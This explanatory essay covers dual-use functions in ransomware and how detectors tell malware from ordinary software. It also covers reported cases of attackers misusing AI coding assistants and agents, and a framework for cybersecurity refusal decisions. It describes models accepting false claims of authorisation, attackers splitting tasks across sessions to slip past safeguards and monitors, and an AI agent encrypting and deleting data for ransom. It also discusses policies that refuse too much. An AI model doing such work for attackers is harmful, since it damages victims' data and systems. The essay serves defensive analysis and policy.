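# Judging code whose parts are legitimate and whose combination is harmful

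## How ransomware and ordinary software use the same functions

Ransomware is software that makes a victim's data unusable so that an attacker can demand payment for its return. Most ransomware encrypts files, which scrambles them so that only the holder of a secret key can read them. Many strains also delete backups, restart themselves when the computer reboots, and avoid security tools. Ordinary programs do these things too. Backup software encrypts archives and deletes old ones, and antivirus software starts when the computer does and resists attempts to shut it down.

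A dual-use function is a software behaviour that serves both legitimate and harmful programs. Two programs can share all their dual-use functions even if only one is used for extortion. This is a problem for coding assistants, which are AI systems that write software on request, and for agents, which carry out longer tasks by editing files and running programs. People have already used such systems to help build ransomware, yet a request for an encryption routine reveals almost nothing about what the routine is for. Judgement should therefore rest on composite intent, which is the purpose shown by a set of requests or functions together but by none of them alone.

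Security researchers faced this problem long before AI could write code. In *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (2016), which described a ransomware detector, Scaife, Carter and colleagues wrote that ransomware is hard to fight partly because its operations are "often difficult to distinguish from those of benign software". *RansomTrack* (2026) found that harmful and harmless programs call many of the same Windows functions for drawing windows, handling text and finding files.

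### The four functions

| Function | What it does | Ordinary programs that need it | What differs in ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Scrambles data so that only a key can restore it | Disk encryption such as Windows' BitLocker; archive programs such as 7-Zip | The attacker keeps the key and demands money for it |
| Backup deletion | Removes stored copies of files, or earlier states of a system | Backup software, which clears out expired copies to free space | It removes the copies the owner needs for recovery, without the owner's agreement |
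| Persistence | Starts a program again after the computer restarts | Antivirus, file-syncing and remote-management software | The owner did not choose the program and may not know it is there |
| Evasion | Keeps people or other software from noticing, examining or stopping a program | Security software that guards itself against malware; copy protection that resists tampering | The program hides from the machine's owner and from the owner's defences |

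Of the functions ransomware uses, encryption most closely resembles what legitimate software does. *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (2026) used Windows' own encryption utility, and the compression programs WinRAR, WinZip and 7-Zip with encryption switched on, to produce harmless activity that looked as much like ransomware as possible. Apostol, in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*, also lists "encryptionless" extortion among current tactics. A judge who looks only for encryption will therefore flag harmless programs and miss some harmful ones.

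Ransomware and ordinary software both delete backups, though this looks more sinister. Scaife and colleagues noted that the ransomware family TeslaCrypt removed the earlier versions of files that Windows keeps, and that other strains wiped a disk's free space to hinder recovery. Backup programs also delete old copies every day under rules their owners have set, and people use wiping tools to make a deletion permanent. If a program deletes last year's archive and keeps last night's, the owner can still restore files. If it deletes every copy and encrypts the originals, the owner can recover them only with the key. That combination is much stronger evidence of ransomware than either act alone, though an owner who is retiring a machine might want both.

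Persistence is weaker evidence of malice, because almost any program that must run all the time needs it. Criminals often get it by installing commercial software. The security company Kaspersky reported in *Prints of darkness* (2026) that attackers had abused remote monitoring and management tools in more than 20% of incidents. IT departments use the same tools to maintain computers remotely.

Evasion is harder to excuse, but it also has honest uses. CryptoDrop, the detector that Scaife and colleagues built, places a component between running programs and the Windows file system, partly so that malware cannot tamper with it. A copy-protection program that Sony BMG shipped in 2005 used much the same technique, placing itself between Windows and other programs, but it did so to hide its own files from the computer's owner.

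### The same program in different hands

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, runs the same code in legitimate and criminal use, so examining the code may do little to distinguish the two. In ordinary use, the owner can always unlock the drive with a 48-digit recovery key. According to Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key*, Windows typically attaches that key to the owner's Microsoft account or, on a work machine, gives it to the organisation's IT department. When Windows turns on device encryption automatically, it saves the key before the protection takes effect, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's guide, *Microsoft 365*. An administrator who turns on full BitLocker encryption by hand chooses where the key goes.

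*A new extortion cocktail*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how criminals used BitLocker against organisations in Mexico and Colombia in May and June 2026. In Colombia the attackers locked a drive that held mostly financial data and asked for $3,000, which the company considered paying. In Mexico they encrypted machines across an organisation, with a separate key for each, and kept their access through commercial remote-management software. In both cases they printed ransom notes on the victims' office printers. The Colombian company had disabled the security software on the affected machine because it conflicted with applications the business needed. Ransomware crews also disable security software, and an analyst could not distinguish the two cases from a log entry showing only that the protection went off.

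Kaspersky described an earlier BitLocker-based threat, ShrinkLocker, in 2024. In December 2025, attackers used BitLocker against Romania's national water authority. Security Affairs reports in *Romanian Waters confirms cyberattack, critical water operations unaffected* that government experts confirmed the use of BitLocker and that the ransom note demanded contact within seven days. TechSpot pointed out that the attackers used Microsoft's tool instead of a custom encryption program. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, notes in *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019, last revised May 2026) that attackers can also lock stored data with a cloud provider's own encryption service.

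A laptop encrypted for protection and one encrypted for ransom differ in who holds the key, and therefore in whether the owner can restore the data. They also differ in whether the owner knew and agreed, whether the owner can remove the software, and whether the person who ran it had authorisation, which is permission from a system's owner to do something to it.

Most of the facts that distinguish ransomware from ordinary software lie outside the code. Suppose a reviewer finds a routine that encrypts a disk and sends the key to another computer. An extortionist could use it to keep control of the data, and an IT department could use it to recover an employee's files after a forgotten password. The code can be identical in both cases, so the reviewer can distinguish them only by knowing who receives the key. A program also usually contains no record of whether the owner agreed to what it does,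 and it can run unchanged on its author's machine or a stranger's.

A ransom demand written into a program is strong evidence of harmful intent, and so is a feature whose only use is to stop the computer's owner from removing the program. But when criminals encrypt files with BitLocker and print the ransom demand on a printer, there may be no harmful program to examine.

### Copy protection that hid from its owners

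The BitLocker cases are easy to judge once the facts are known. Sony BMG's copy protection is harder to judge because the company had a lawful aim and never held anyone's files to ransom.

In 2005 Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed software on Windows computers to limit copying. The software came from two outside suppliers, whose systems were called XCP and MediaMax. According to Halderman and Felten's analysis of both systems, *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 Sony titles and over 20 million discs. The public learned of the software on October 31, 2005, when Mark Russinovich, who had helped write a tool for finding hidden software, reported finding XCP on one of his own machines.

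XCP loaded a component early in the computer's start-up that hid the program's files and processes from ordinary administration tools. Any other program could use this concealment, and at least two pieces of malware did. MediaMax installed itself before showing a licence agreement. If the customer declined, it stayed on the machine and, in some common circumstances, set itself to run every time the computer started. Neither system came with an uninstaller on the disc. To get XCP's first uninstaller, a customer had to fill in two web forms, install more software and wait days for each of two emails. The later uninstallers, released after public complaints, opened serious security holes of their own.

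Halderman and Felten concluded that both systems seemed to fit the consensus definition of spyware because the software collected data without disclosure, was installed without informed consent and could not readily be removed. All three reasons concern what the owner knew and could control, and none concerns the limits on copying.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took a similar position. Its January 2007 announcement, *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, quoted its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, as saying "Consumers' computers belong to them". Sony BMG settled without admitting a violation. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*, that state's complaint also alleged unauthorised access to computers, a charge more common in cases against intruders.

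The settlement shows what would have made the same functions acceptable. Under the terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), Sony BMG could keep using copy protection if it told customers on screen what the software would do, got their consent, did not hide the files and provided a reasonable way to uninstall them. The order itself (FTC, 2007) required the on-screen disclosure to be unavoidable and to come before installation. The FTC allowed one file to remain after uninstallation, the counter that recorded how many copies a customer had made, as long as the company disclosed this beforehand and the file did no harm. Such a file would look damning to anyone reading the code without the disclosure. Microsoft applies a comparable test to Windows programs today, classing software as "unwanted" if it does not keep owners informed and in control.

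A lawful purpose did not excuse software that deceived the computer's owner, but disclosure could excuse much behaviour that looks suspicious. Concealment is a partial exception. Anyone who examined XCP could see that it hid from the computer's owner, and the FTC barred such hiding outright.

### How detectors came to combine weak signals

Traditional antivirus software compares a program with samples of known malware, which works poorly against new strains. Scaife and colleagues had CryptoDrop watch the user's documents instead, and look for changes of the kind that ransomware has to make. It had three primary indicators:

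- the file's type changes;
- the new contents no longer resemble the old;
- the data a program writes look more random than the data it reads.

The measure of randomness was Shannon entropy, the sum over all 256 byte values of P × log₂(1/P), where P is the share of bytes with that value. It runs from 0 to 8, and well-encrypted data come close to 8. Two secondary indicators were deleting many documents and reading many types of file while writing few.

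Each indicator has innocent causes. A software upgrade can change a document's type, compression raises entropy almost as much as encryption does, and a word processor reads pictures and sound but writes a single document. CryptoDrop therefore kept a running score for each program. If a program showed all three primary indicators, CryptoDrop raised its score sharply and lowered its alarm threshold. When a program's score crossed the threshold, CryptoDrop froze the program's disk access and asked the user whether to let it continue.

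The detector caught all 492 working ransomware samples in the test, drawn from 14 families, after a median loss of 10 files out of 5,099. All three primary indicators appeared in 93% of the samples. None of the thirty ordinary Windows programs that Scaife and colleagues tested showed all three, and only 7-Zip set off the alarm, while archiving the user's documents folder. Microsoft Excel scored 150 and the photo program Adobe Lightroom scored 107, both below the threshold of 200.

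The rate of one false alarm in thirty programs depends heavily on which programs were tested. The list included music players, browsers and chat programs, and 7-Zip was the obvious ransomware lookalike. The researchers expected encryption programs such as PGP to trigger the alarm when applied to many documents. They also argued that an innocent program would rarely trigger all three primary indicators, because the chance of triggering all three is the product of the separate chances. That holds only if the indicators err independently. When a program encrypts files at their owner's request, the encryption can change the files' type, their resemblance to the earlier versions and their randomness all at once.

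According to the CryptoDrop paper, the system cannot determine whether the user or ransomware is encrypting a set of documents, so it prompts the user, who normally knows.

Later researchers tested their detectors on harmless programs that are harder to tell apart from ransomware. The ten harmless programs in *SHIELD* (2025) included 7-Zip, the encryption program VeraCrypt and the disk-wiping tool Eraser. The detector in *ranDecepter* (2025) flagged none of 45 ordinary applications, including 7-Zip and VeraCrypt, because it looked for ransom notes and for file extensions that known ransomware uses. Those signs are useful when they appear, but Scaife and colleagues had designed CryptoDrop not to rely on ransom demands, reasoning that they might never appear, or might appear too late to save the data.

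Some newer ransomware encrypts only parts of each file, which leaves a weaker statistical trace. Entropy alone was already unreliable because, as *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) explains, compressed files look nearly as random as encrypted ones. Instead of using statistics, *Rhea* (2026) checks from the cloud whether a file still follows the rules of its own format. On 78 ransomware samples, it identified every encrypted file with no false positives. This is a better way to detect whether a file has been damaged or encrypted, but it cannot show who intended the change, since a document encrypted in place by its owner would fail the same check.

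The detector in *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) goes further by checking authorisation as well as scoring behaviour. It enforces permissions that tie a particular user and program to particular folders, so even a trusted encryption tool works only where somebody has allowed it. It still raised false alarms, at a rate of about 1–2% for the version based on a learned model and 0.5–1.0% for the version based on rules, and these clustered in archiving, file syncing and software builds. The review *Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists high detection with few false alarms as a significant challenge.

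### From programs to requests

CryptoDrop could add up weak signals because everything a program did to the user's documents passed through one point. A coding assistant may not have access to the whole task, because someone can split a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless (decomposition) and spread them over several sessions. A session is one conversation or agent run, after which the model keeps no memory unless a separate system supplies it. An assistant that rates each request by its content alone is like a detector with a single indicator and no running score.

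Developers can add a monitor, a second system that reads what users ask or what a model does and flags suspected misuse. Whether a monitor can do the work of CryptoDrop's scoreboard depends on how much of the history it can read. Unlike a file-system detector, the assistant can ask what the software is for and whose machine it will run on before the code exists. The answer may be false, and a model usually cannot check who owns a computer.

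## Recorded cases of AI help with harmful software

Attackers have lied to AI models about having permission, and some have divided their work so that no single request revealed its purpose. The evidence comes mostly from AI developers and security companies, neither of which usually sees a whole case. Developers can see what users ask for on their own platforms, while security companies can see what attackers do to victims or what they leave exposed on their own machines.

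### Misuse that developers found on their own platforms

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based seller who used the company's commercial model, Claude, to develop several versions of a ransomware program. The seller offered them on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 but claimed they were for education and research. The software encrypted files, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps and evaded security tools. The seller apparently could not write or repair those parts without Claude.

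Anthropic banned the account, then added new ways to detect malware that users upload, modify or generate. It did not say when or how it detected the seller. The first sales listing dates from January 17, 2025, seven months before the report, so the safeguards at the time did not stop Claude from contributing to a product that went on sale. The report names no victims. It also does not reproduce the seller's requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seller divided the work, lied about its purpose, or asked openly.

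The report also describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month. The criminal's standing instructions to the agent included a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic's investigators found the case by searching for misuse, and the company began building an automated screening tool for such activity only afterwards.

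Automatic checks banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean group before they had sent any requests. The group was using internet addresses and domains that earlier public reports had tied to it, so the checks did not depend on what the accounts requested. Speed matters because code spreads quickly. In another case, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating it, so reviewing the session the next day would have been too late.

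In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers had convinced Claude that they were a security firm doing defensive tests. The percentage comes from Anthropic, and outsiders do not have the logs to check it. GTG-1002 was spying and did not deploy ransomware, but its cover story also exploited Claude's inability to verify a claim of authorisation.

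According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Chinese-speaking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so that each new session could resume the campaign. This gave the group's agents a memory of the whole operation, which a monitor would also need in order to follow it.

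### Prompt logs that attackers left behind

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, described logs of what attackers had typed into coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of the logs also recorded the models' objections, which Anthropic's accounts mostly leave out.

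Talos found attackers dividing risky work across sessions and files, and judged this an effective way around safeguards. Most attackers did not need to do this, because saying they had permission was usually enough. A monitor that only detects divided work would therefore miss many attackers who falsely claimed permission.

In one log, a user asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model asked about the target, accepted the answer and built the tool. It began to object later, when it appeared that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then the user had the basic tool. The first request had contained no sign of the televisions, so judging that request alone more strictly might not have helped.

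The strongest evidence that decomposition works in real attacks comes from Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. Talos credits the division of work for this, but it had no comparison with the same models given the same work undivided.

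Refusals were also inconsistent within a single operation. One operator's logs covered 64 sessions of security testing. In one session, the model refused to attack a live website without written permission. In others, it accepted the operator's brief claim to own the site or server, then helped with attacks on passwords.

Talos's analysts often could not tell from the logs whether a person doing security testing had a client. One set of logs appeared to come from a legitimate researcher, whose instructions to the model listed the systems that their owner had opened to testing. The analysts were also careful about what they attributed to AI. On the servers of a cryptocurrency-mining operation, they found AI in use throughout but no conversation that tied it to the mining tools. Talos described no ransomware case and did not say how many logs it held or what share of requests the models refused.

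### Ransomware run by an agent

In July 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. The report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), is based on more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker sent through a compromised server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a second server, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It then deleted whole databases.

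Clark gave several reasons for thinking that a language model was making the decisions. The code included a running commentary on why each action was worthwhile, which people rarely write in throwaway scripts. When a login failed, the attacker had a working fix within 31 seconds. The attacker also acted on ordinary written text planted in the target, which a fixed script would have ignored. The commentary is the weakest evidence, because a person could have had a model write the scripts in advance, while the quick fix and the response to planted text both required decisions during the attack.

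Clark told CyberScoop that a person still chose the victim and set up the attacking servers (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who compared that person to an amateur. The agent had encrypted the records without storing the key, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying. In the BitLocker cases, by contrast, the criminals held the key.

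Much about the operation remains unknown:

- Clark could not see the agent's configuration or instructions. CyberScoop reported evidence that the attack used several models, but Clark's own account says only that the agent searched the server for access keys to several companies' models. The published evidence therefore does not identify the model, or show whether its developer noticed anything.
- Nobody has established where the password for the second server came from.
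- The ransom note's Bitcoin address is a standard example in programming documentation and also a working wallet. The model may have repeated it from its training data, or the operator may have supplied it.
- The only evidence of data theft is a comment in the agent's code.
- The planted text suggests that the first server was a decoy for observing attackers, though Clark does not say so.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the operator returned later in July with a better tool, a purpose-built ransomware program that used the same contact address. It targeted about 180 file types, including the files that store trained AI models, and it protected the encryption key so that the operator could later sell it back. Most of the signs that an AI agent was involved came from the scripts that delivered the program, so a person may have written the program itself.

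*AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker used a commercial coding assistant to coordinate about a dozen agents, which wrote malware and tested it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), Sophos discovered the work when malicious files set off alerts on a customer's network, rather than through the coding assistant's own defences.

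### A prototype mistaken for criminal ransomware

PromptLock is a research prototype from New York University, so it does not belong among these cases. The security company ESET came across it in August 2025, and early reports treated it as AI-powered ransomware found in the wild. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a model of a possible threat, and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* also describes the sample as part of an academic study. No criminal is known to have used it against a victim.

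The PromptLock prototype showed that a program can carry instructions in ordinary language and have a model write the harmful code while the program runs. Someone who inspected the program beforehand would find no encryption routine to judge. PromptLock also used a locally hosted model, so no AI company could have read the requests.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found a similar program called MalTerminal, which prompted a commercial model to generate ransomware. Traces in the code strongly suggested that a security researcher or company had made it. Both programs are evidence of what models can do, but they should not be counted as attacks.

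### Whether AI has changed ransomware crews

In *LLMs & Ransomware* (December 2025), SentinelOne's SentinelLABS argued that language models were speeding up ransomware crews without transforming them. Criminals were using AI for the same tasks as ordinary businesses, such as drafting messages, translating, and sorting large amounts of data. Competent crews worked faster and in more languages, and beginners became capable sooner, but the researchers saw no new category of attack. They also warned that public knowledge of how attackers use AI was "severely limited", which made it easy to read too much into a few striking cases. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly holds that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime.

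The 2026 cases do not contradict the claim about techniques. Clark wrote that none of JADEPUFFER's individual techniques was new, and Sophos took the same view of the methods its attacker used.

The cases suggest that AI can change who is able to carry out an attack, as well as make existing crews faster. In the JADEPUFFER attack, an agent did work that would normally need a skilled person, for an operator who seems to have lacked that skill. Anthropic's 2026 report found that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

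So far this change has appeared in only a handful of operations, and one of them went badly wrong because its encryption key was lost. After Sysdig's first report, the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox wrote that it considered autonomous agents' code unreliable and had seen no packaged toolkits for such attacks on sale. JADEPUFFER's second program fixed the problem with the key within weeks, so the code may not stay unreliable.

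### Why caught cases cannot show how common divided requests are

Every case above became public because somebody caught it, and each way of catching attackers leaves others out of view.

| Evidence | How it came to light | Who could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 extortion case | Investigators searched the company's own platform | People using other companies' models, or models on their own machines |
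| Cisco Talos's prompt logs | Attackers exposed their files online | Attackers who secured or deleted their logs |
| Clark's first JADEPUFFER report | Sysdig captured code sent through a compromised server | Agents that attacked servers Sysdig could not observe |
| Sophos' malware case | Files set off alerts on a customer's network | Attackers who tested their malware elsewhere |

The gaps are probably largest for decomposition, because people divide a task to avoid being noticed. To illustrate the possible error with invented figures, suppose that 100 attackers ask openly for harmful code and another 100 divide their requests, and that a developer catches half of the first group and 5% of the second. The developer would see 55 cases, of which only five, or 9%, involved divided requests, when the true share was half.

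Published cases may also overstate how much of the misuse that companies catch involves decomposition, if companies prefer to write about ingenious attackers. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Stolen accounts add uncertainty. One political hacker in the same report worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

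The incident reports show that some attackers divide tasks into separate requests and that some succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens. Controlled tests can measure how many divided tasks a safeguard catches, because the testers create the tasks, but they can't measure how many attackers try this method.

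## Judging a single request

An assistant usually has to answer a request before anyone knows what the user will ask for next. It can consider what the answer would enable someone to do and what the user says the answer is for. Researchers and AI developers disagree about how much the user's explanation should count.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* leaves the requester's explanation out of the decision. Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI-security company Irregular, published the framework in February 2026 to help developers decide which cybersecurity requests a model should refuse. They had noticed that three leading models responded differently to two requests for the same actions, which were to copy files that probably contained passwords from cloud storage and erase the logs. All three models refused the request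 that opened with a malicious purpose and complied with the one that didn't, so an attacker could get the same help by not mentioning the purpose.

### Five ratings for one request

The framework replaces the single question of whether a request is malicious with five ratings of its content.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or nearly full |
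| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would show | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
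| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often legitimate users would ask for this or something very similar | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Contribution is a share of the total workload, so a model that does the one difficult part of an attack contributes more than a model that does three trivial parts. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, looking for common security flaws in it contributes minimally, and writing working attacks on those flaws contributes meaningfully. When an answer could serve several kinds of attack, the rater judges it by the one it would advance most. For example, a routine that encrypts every file in a folder helps little with data theft but a great deal with ransomware, so the rater would judge it by its contribution to ransomware.

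Technical complexity means how advanced the answer is, regardless of the user's skill, and it can count for or against helping. If the answer is elementary, an attacker could find it with a search engine, so refusing achieves little. An expert-level answer could give a beginner an attack previously out of reach, but it could equally give a small company a defence it couldn't afford to hire someone to build.

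One of the paper's examples, a request to encrypt the contents of a Windows system folder on a remote machine, comes close to ransomware. The experts judged that it had negligible defensive benefit and almost no legitimate use. People routinely encrypt documents and whole disks, but hardly anyone has a reason to encrypt the operating system's own components in place. The target of an encryption routine can therefore be evidence of its purpose, even when the user explains nothing.

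Linder and colleagues combine the ratings into two quantities. The offensive utility of an answer depends on how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success and on how much harm the attack would do. For a given attack, that amounts to

offensive utility = increase in the chance of success × harm if the attack succeeds.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer raises an attack's chance of success, and the risk rating reflects the harm the attack would do. One answer could support several attacks, so the developer repeats the estimate for each and takes either the average or the worst case.

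The choice between the average and the worst case matters because adding minor misuses lowers the average but not the worst case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a routine for deleting backups would raise the chance of a $1 million ransomware attack by one percentage point, an expected loss of $10,000. It would also raise the chance of a $1,000 act of vandalism by 20 points, an expected loss of $200. The average is $5,100. If the rater adds four more minor misuses worth $200 each, the average falls to about $1,800, although the routine is no safer, while the worst case stays at $10,000.

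Defensive value combines the defensive benefit of an answer with how often legitimate users need it. The researchers therefore estimate harm for one answer but benefit across everybody who asks. They argue that a few capable attackers cause most of the damage, while the benefit to defenders accumulates over many ordinary uses. That is a fair description of cybercrime, but a refusal policy also applies to every attacker who sends the request. To correct for this, the researchers suggest adding a rating for how often illegitimate users ask and considering the ratio between the two frequencies.

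### How the experts chose the dimensions

Cybersecurity practitioners and AI-safety specialists wrote requests that they expected to be benign, dual-use or malicious. They rated these on a trial set of dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose. Then they looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they redefined a dimension or added a new one to capture the difference. They dropped dimensions that did not help to separate these pairs, and stopped when they could find no more obvious pairs.

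This procedure is good at finding omissions. It does not show that two experts would rate the same request alike, or that the ratings predict harm. Linder and colleagues call the result a synthesis of expert judgement rather than an objective measurement. They saw only minor disagreement about contribution, but expected frequency was highly subjective because experts relied on what they had seen at their own workplaces. For frequency, they recommend using data on real requests instead. Experts also disagreed about whether extracting data from a particular Windows password database takes an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's.

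Two of the paper's examples show how unstable ratings can be. In both, the user asks the model to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to chosen internet addresses. An administrator might want this for a busy backup server, and a thief might want it to steal data unnoticed. The experts rated one request as quite uncommon, medium risk, and a minimal contribution to an attack, and the other as quite common, low risk, and contributing nothing or almost nothing.

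The request with the stricter ratings mentioned data transfers outside business hours, which may explain part of the difference. In the other request, the exclusion was one step in setting up intrusion detection, and that defensive work probably made the evasion look more innocent. Anyone who judges combinations of functions risks the same mistake, because a mostly legitimate request can still contain the one part an attacker needs.

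### From ratings to a policy

A developer turns the ratings into decisions with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Linder and colleagues give three example trees but don't recommend any of them.

The strictest tree uses only two criteria, offensive risk and defensive benefit, and allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit at least moderate. The researchers say it would certainly refuse too many requests. For example, it would refuse a request to review an organisation's domain-name settings and suggest protections, including some against forged email, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Yet they also thought that this would contribute nothing to an attack and would have significant defensive benefit.

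The other two trees use all five ratings. If a request has a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit, the most permissive tree allows it whether such requests are quite common or quite uncommon among legitimate users. The intermediate tree allows it if they are quite common and refuses it if they are quite uncommon. Defensive benefit can also change the decision. The intermediate tree allows a quite common request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk and expert-level complexity if the benefit is significant, but refuses it if the benefit is moderate.

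This method lets people see what they disagree about. Two companies could accept the same ratings and still draw different trees, because one sells to security professionals and the other to schools. A rule that bans a topic such as "hacking" hides that choice. But the experts in this study rated requests by hand, and the researchers leave automatic rating to later work, so the paper can't show how accurately a model would rate millions of requests or how many attacks any of the trees would prevent.

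### Two requests about starting software automatically

Linder and colleagues tried the framework on persistence, using two nearly identical requests from an earlier paper by Lukošiūtė and Swanda. One user asks how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts, and the other asks how to make a script run whenever somebody logs in to Windows. Both also want to automate the process.

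The researchers compared their ratings with three established ways of classifying attacks. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues attack techniques, while Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and the attack life cycle from Mandiant, a security company, divide an intrusion into stages.

| | Network device | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK technique | Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts | Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts |
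| Cyber Kill Chain stage | Installation | Installation |
| Mandiant stage | Maintain presence | Maintain presence |
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Low |
| Technical complexity | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency among legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

The three classifications treat the requests alike because they record what an attacker would be doing, which in both cases is making a program survive a restart or a new login. They don't record who else does the same thing. Administrators set up start-up programs on Windows every day, antivirus software has a good chance of catching a malicious one, and the method takes little skill. But few people have an ordinary reason to add their own start-up software to a Meraki device. Such devices are also worse at detecting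 intruders, and the task takes an expert, so a model's help would be more useful to an attacker.

The comparison shows that a list of attack techniques makes a poor list of things to refuse. It is less clear that the framework would lead to different decisions. Both requests have negligible defensive benefit, so the strictest tree would refuse both, and a Windows user could not get help starting a program at login. The paper's text describes the Windows request as having "meaningful defensive relevance", which does not fit the negligible rating in its table.

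The defensive-benefit scale counts only improvements to security. Converting photographs from one format to another therefore also rates as negligible, though no developer would refuse to do it. A developer needs an earlier step that decides which requests are about cybersecurity, so that the ratings apply only to those. Dual-use functions are hard to sort this way because the people who write file-syncing or backup programs would not describe their work as security.

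### Whether a stated purpose should count

Linder and colleagues ignore stated purpose because anyone can invent one. The recorded cases, from GTG-1002 to the logs that Cisco Talos read, support their reasoning. If a model relaxes its rules whenever a user makes a particular claim, those rules don't protect anyone from an attacker who knows to make that claim.

The opposing argument is that permission is what makes security work legitimate. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A good tester does what an intruder would do, so a rating of content can't separate the two when they ask for the same tool. Anthropic tied legitimacy to permission when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model and described the model's classifiers, which are monitors that detect and block dangerous requests. The company sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: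 prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It wrote that in high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing and persistence, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block high-risk dual-use requests until the company had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. It agreed that authorisation matters but did not accept a user's word as evidence of it. Linder and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could give more access to users whose identity they have checked. Both Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the OpenAI scheme described in The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* now offer vetted professionals models that block or refuse fewer requests.

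Anthropic's categories also show how hard it is to keep purpose out of a rule about content. Anthropic prohibits ransomware, which it describes as encryption for extortion, but does not list encryption on its own. A classifier that receives a plain encryption routine must work out from the rest of the request whether the aim is extortion, and often the request will give no clue. Anthropic prohibits evasion of security software outright, even though it acknowledges that defenders use it regularly, because the potential harm is so high and the technique so common in real attacks. This is roughly what Linder and colleagues propose, which is to weigh the offensive risk against the defensive benefit.

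Malicious purposes deserve separate treatment, because people have little reason to invent them. The weight of a statement as evidence depends on how much more often harmful users make it than legitimate users do:

odds of harm after the statement = odds before × (share of harmful users who make it ÷ share of legitimate users who make it).

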